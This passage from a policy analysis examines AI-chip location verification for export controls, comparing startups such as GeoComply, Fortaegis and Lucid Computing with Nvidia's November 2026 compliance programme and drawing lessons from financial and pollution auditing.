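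GeoComply is the most established of the three. It checks where people are when they place a bet or stream a film, and NBC News lists FanDuel, Amazon Prime Video and the BBC among its customers. The investment firms Blackstone and Atairos bought stakes in it in 2021, so it isn't really a startup. It says its technology is on more than 200 million devices.

For AI chips, GeoComply offers the timing method described earlier. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a joint paper by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, adds that the landmark servers should regularly time one another. If an intruder had moved or altered a server, its timings would then not match the others. Neither the paper nor GeoComply's product page, *Location verification for export controls*, reports a trial on AI chips, and the product page names no chipmaker as a customer.

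The 200 million devices are weak evidence that the method works on chips, because phones and laptops can use satellite positioning and a chip in a data centre can't. GeoComply's experience with people who try to fake their location is more relevant. It is worrying, though, that the customer sets the risk thresholds and decides what happens after an alarm. If the customer is an exporter, the company with the most to lose from an alarm also controls how sensitive the alarm system is.

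Fortaegis, based in Amsterdam, is designing a secure processor that identifies itself by tiny manufacturing variations unique to each chip. Its founder claims to have ended the usual trade-off between security and speed, according to The Quantum Insider's *Startup Fortaegis Says Its Hardware Ready for Today's Security Challenges* (2025), but no independent test appears to support him. IO+'s *Dutch startup Fortaegis reinvents AI chip security* reports that the company has $10 million from Serendipity Capital, is in talks about another $10 million, and has a chip due in 2027. *Dutch chip‑security company Fortaegis partners with TNO* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 2028 as the target for fully custom chips, with products on reprogrammable chips coming first.

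That is late for the Chip Security Act, whose first requirements could apply from December 2027. The processor would also protect its own secrets rather than those of an Nvidia chip beside it. To protect the Nvidia chip, it would have to sit in the path of that chip's data, like the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design, and Nvidia would have to help install it there.

Multibeam makes machines that draw circuit patterns with beams of electrons. Chip factories normally print the same pattern on every chip, but an electron beam can draw a different one each time, so a factory could build a unique identity into each chip. No maker of AI accelerators appears to use Multibeam's machines for tracking. To do so, a maker would have to persuade its manufacturer, usually TSMC, to add a step to production.

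### Lucid Computing and the security-chip makers

Lucid Computing is developing a way to prove how and where an AI workload ran. It runs the workload on confidential-computing hardware, which keeps the cloud provider's staff out, and issues a certificate stating which model ran, what safety checks were active and where the data were. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, adds that the company contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open industry standard for proving which jurisdiction a chip is in.

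Lucid has little public record so far. In April 2026, Lucid Computing's *Lucid Developer Platform* still described the product as a "private alpha", an invitation-only early trial. The company says its evidence covers more than 36 sets of regulations, but it doesn't name a regulator that has accepted any of it.

Customers can check Lucid Computing's results themselves by downloading the raw evidence and comparing the signatures against certificates from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* recommends this because customers then have to trust only the hardware maker's cryptography. The check doesn't address doubts about the hardware makers themselves, such as Nvidia.

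Makers of tamper-evident hardware are harder to find. The closest may be ZeroRISC, which sells products based on OpenTitan, an open-source design for a "root of trust" (the small circuit that checks a machine's software at start-up). It has raised $10 million, and its first commercial chip, made by Nuvoton, shipped in early 2024, according to Enterprise Security Tech. An open design would help with a treaty because rival governments could both inspect it, but they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design. No company, including ZeroRISC, appears to make a casing that disables an AI accelerator when somebody opens it.

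Older security companies have also worked on this. Caspia Technologies, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, has machines ping their neighbours so that a server can detect when it is moved away from the others. This would catch the theft of one server but not the removal of a whole room of them, and the largest alleged smuggling schemes moved thousands of servers. Infineon calculated in 2020 that programming chips in a secure, isolated room to support location tracking would raise the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5, and decided against it. An extra $3 would hardly matter on an H100, though securing such a complex chip would probably cost more.

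### Public and charitable money

Most of the available public and charitable funding supports research or company formation, and very little buys a working service. TNO, a Dutch public research institute, has taken a stake in Fortaegis and promised long-term research support. The British agency ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG work. Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders*, a British state call for startups, asks for tools to audit AI systems and check compliance, but it isn't specifically about chips.

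Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator that worked with Lucid, has sought money on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, to support five to ten more teams. It says companies from its first group raised significant further funding and signed contracts with customers such as xAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't give results for each company, so it's unclear how much of this, if any, went to Lucid.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to explore location verification for AI chips, Transformer reports. This gave the idea political support, but a startup also needs a paying customer.

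### What holds the startups back

A timing test needs a signed reply from the chip, and the chipmaker controls the key, firmware and certificate used to produce and verify it. A startup can write better software for the landmark servers, but it can't make an Nvidia chip sign a reply without Nvidia's help. EQTY Lab, whose product keeps a signed record of the code and data used in AI work, got its software onto new Nvidia and Intel chips through a joint project with both companies, according to a speaker in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. If Nvidia had refused, EQTY Lab would have had no obvious alternative.

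The other difficulty is demand, because a data centre gains nothing from proving where its chips are unless a regulator or supplier asks. GeoComply's precedent comes from sanctions. The US Treasury's sanctions office recommends using location data to keep out users in banned countries, and GeoComply says American authorities have fined financial companies billions of dollars in five years for serving such users. Those fines give financial companies a reason to pay for location checks. No comparable duty exists for chips yet, and the Chip Security Act might let exporters comply through inspections or a signed statement.

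Even with a legal duty, the startups would have to compete with Nvidia, which offers Fleet Intelligence for free. They could also lose the largest customers, since The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* reports that Google already uses its own similar systems.

The market may be small. The largest server network in the IAPS estimate would cost $12.5 million a year. A company that charged twice that would take in $25 million a year, or $25 a chip if it covered a million chips. That is 0.1% of the price of a $25,000 H100, so chip owners could easily afford it. But if six companies shared the business, each would take in only about $4 million a year, which is not much for a company that has to pay engineers.

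The startups' best argument is that an independent checker is more credible, because it has no chips to sell and loses nothing by reporting one missing. It can also run its own landmark servers, so Nvidia couldn't alter the measured times. Nvidia would only have to provide a list of genuine chips' certificates and firmware that lets those chips answer outsiders. The Commerce Department could require chipmakers to give both to any accredited checker. The checker would still have to trust Nvidia about which keys are genuine and who holds copies, which is a reasonable risk for export control but not for a treaty with China.

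### Nvidia's programme of 30 November 2026

Unlike the startups, Nvidia already holds the keys, writes the firmware and can refuse to supply a customer. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify before House committees, it announced a stricter compliance programme. The table draws mainly on Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, which follows the press release closely.

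| Measure | What Nvidia announced | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Compulsory for neoclouds outside the US, for use in BIS audits | Start date, exact method of checking location, penalty for refusing |
| Site checks | Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery | How often, with how much notice |
| Remote-access rule | Nvidia will apply the November rule worldwide | How Nvidia will find out who a neocloud's customers are |
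| Senior staff | A compliance chief who reports to Huang and the board, and a team to assess the security risk of products and customers | Whether they can stop a sale that Huang wants |

TecnoAndroid points out that the programme lacks a start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that it lacks penalties. The lack of penalties matters more, because if a neocloud removes the software, Nvidia could warn it, stop supplying it or tell BIS, but the programme doesn't commit Nvidia to doing any of these.

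The requirement also leaves gaps because it covers only foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, and not resellers or firms that buy chips for their own use. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. The new requirement would have covered that customer only if it was a neocloud, and a smuggler could easily claim to be another kind of business.

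TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* adds that Nvidia has not said how many chips the requirement applies to, so the 100,000 already on the system might be most of the chips in foreign neoclouds or a small fraction of them.

Still, a chipmaker can act much faster than a government. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS put the company on its Entity List. It has also reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. No official had to prove anything in court, which makes enforcement easier but is hard on honest buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, who said the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But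 he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. His willingness gives some support to the argument in the June letter, though for Nvidia's free tool rather than a startup's.

### Nvidia's conflict of interest

Nvidia loses money when it refuses to sell a chip, and finding diverted chips embarrasses it. Its record on regulation fits those incentives. In January 2025 it attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Later that year, with White House backing, it led a lobbying campaign that got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese customers could.

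The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, confronted Huang at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports that Banks claimed Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang said he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, although he had called it that to reporters a year earlier. In its announcement three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it had always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, which is hard to reconcile with its campaign against the Gain AI Act.

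China is still worth a lot to Nvidia. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but Eastland reports that the company earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, a rate of nearly $10 billion a year.

Nvidia now says it wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and it supports a law to strengthen the legal basis for the remote-access rule. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). The change may be sincere, but it came after the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and just before his testimony. If pressure produced the programme, Nvidia may let it lapse when the pressure eases, and nothing in the announcement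 would prevent that.

Neoclouds have a separate reason for concern, because Fleet Intelligence shows Nvidia how their chips are running and Nvidia also decides how many chips each of them can buy. Knowing how busy a neocloud's chips are gives Nvidia an advantage in negotiations. An independent operator could collect only the location data.

### What financial audit suggests

Investors have long relied on private auditors supervised by public authorities. A company listed on a stock exchange must pay an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and the authorities can punish a firm that does this badly. A chip-tracking industry would probably look similar, with the same drawback that companies pay the firms that check them.

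Audits have failed when the auditor had too much to lose. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a severe audit could have cost it far more than the audit fee. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and set up a public board to inspect auditors' work. The board found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. The overall rate is probably lower because the board concentrates on risky audits, but the figure shows that many audits are still poor even though auditors are now inspected.

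Audit has also failed when the checker accepted documents in place of direct evidence. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. For years its auditor, EY, had accepted papers from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balance with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. The alleged Super Micro scheme also relied on trust in documents, in this case false leases for data-centre space. A timed and signed reply from a chip is direct evidence, as confirmation from the bank would have been, provided that neither the seller nor the owner controls the server that measures it.

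The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution checks in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit whatever the true level. Economists led by Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator to change this system for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and retested a sample of their readings. At those plants, false reports of pollution within the limit fell by about 80%, and pollution fell too.

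The same arrangement would work for chips. BIS could collect a small fee on each exported chip, assign accredited checkers at random and retest some of their results from its own servers. GeoComply or Lucid could then be paid for checking without depending on the exporters' goodwill. Nvidia could also run Fleet Intelligence, but somebody else would have to audit its results for BIS, as with a company's own accounts.

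Penalties are harder to transfer from accounting to chips. A criminal conviction put Arthur Andersen out of business in 2002, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Andersen's clients could move to four other large accounting firms. The United States has no comparable substitute for Nvidia, so a threat to shut it out of the market would not be credible. Fines and personal liability are more realistic. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Congress could similarly require Huang and his new compliance chief to certify where Nvidia's exported chips are.
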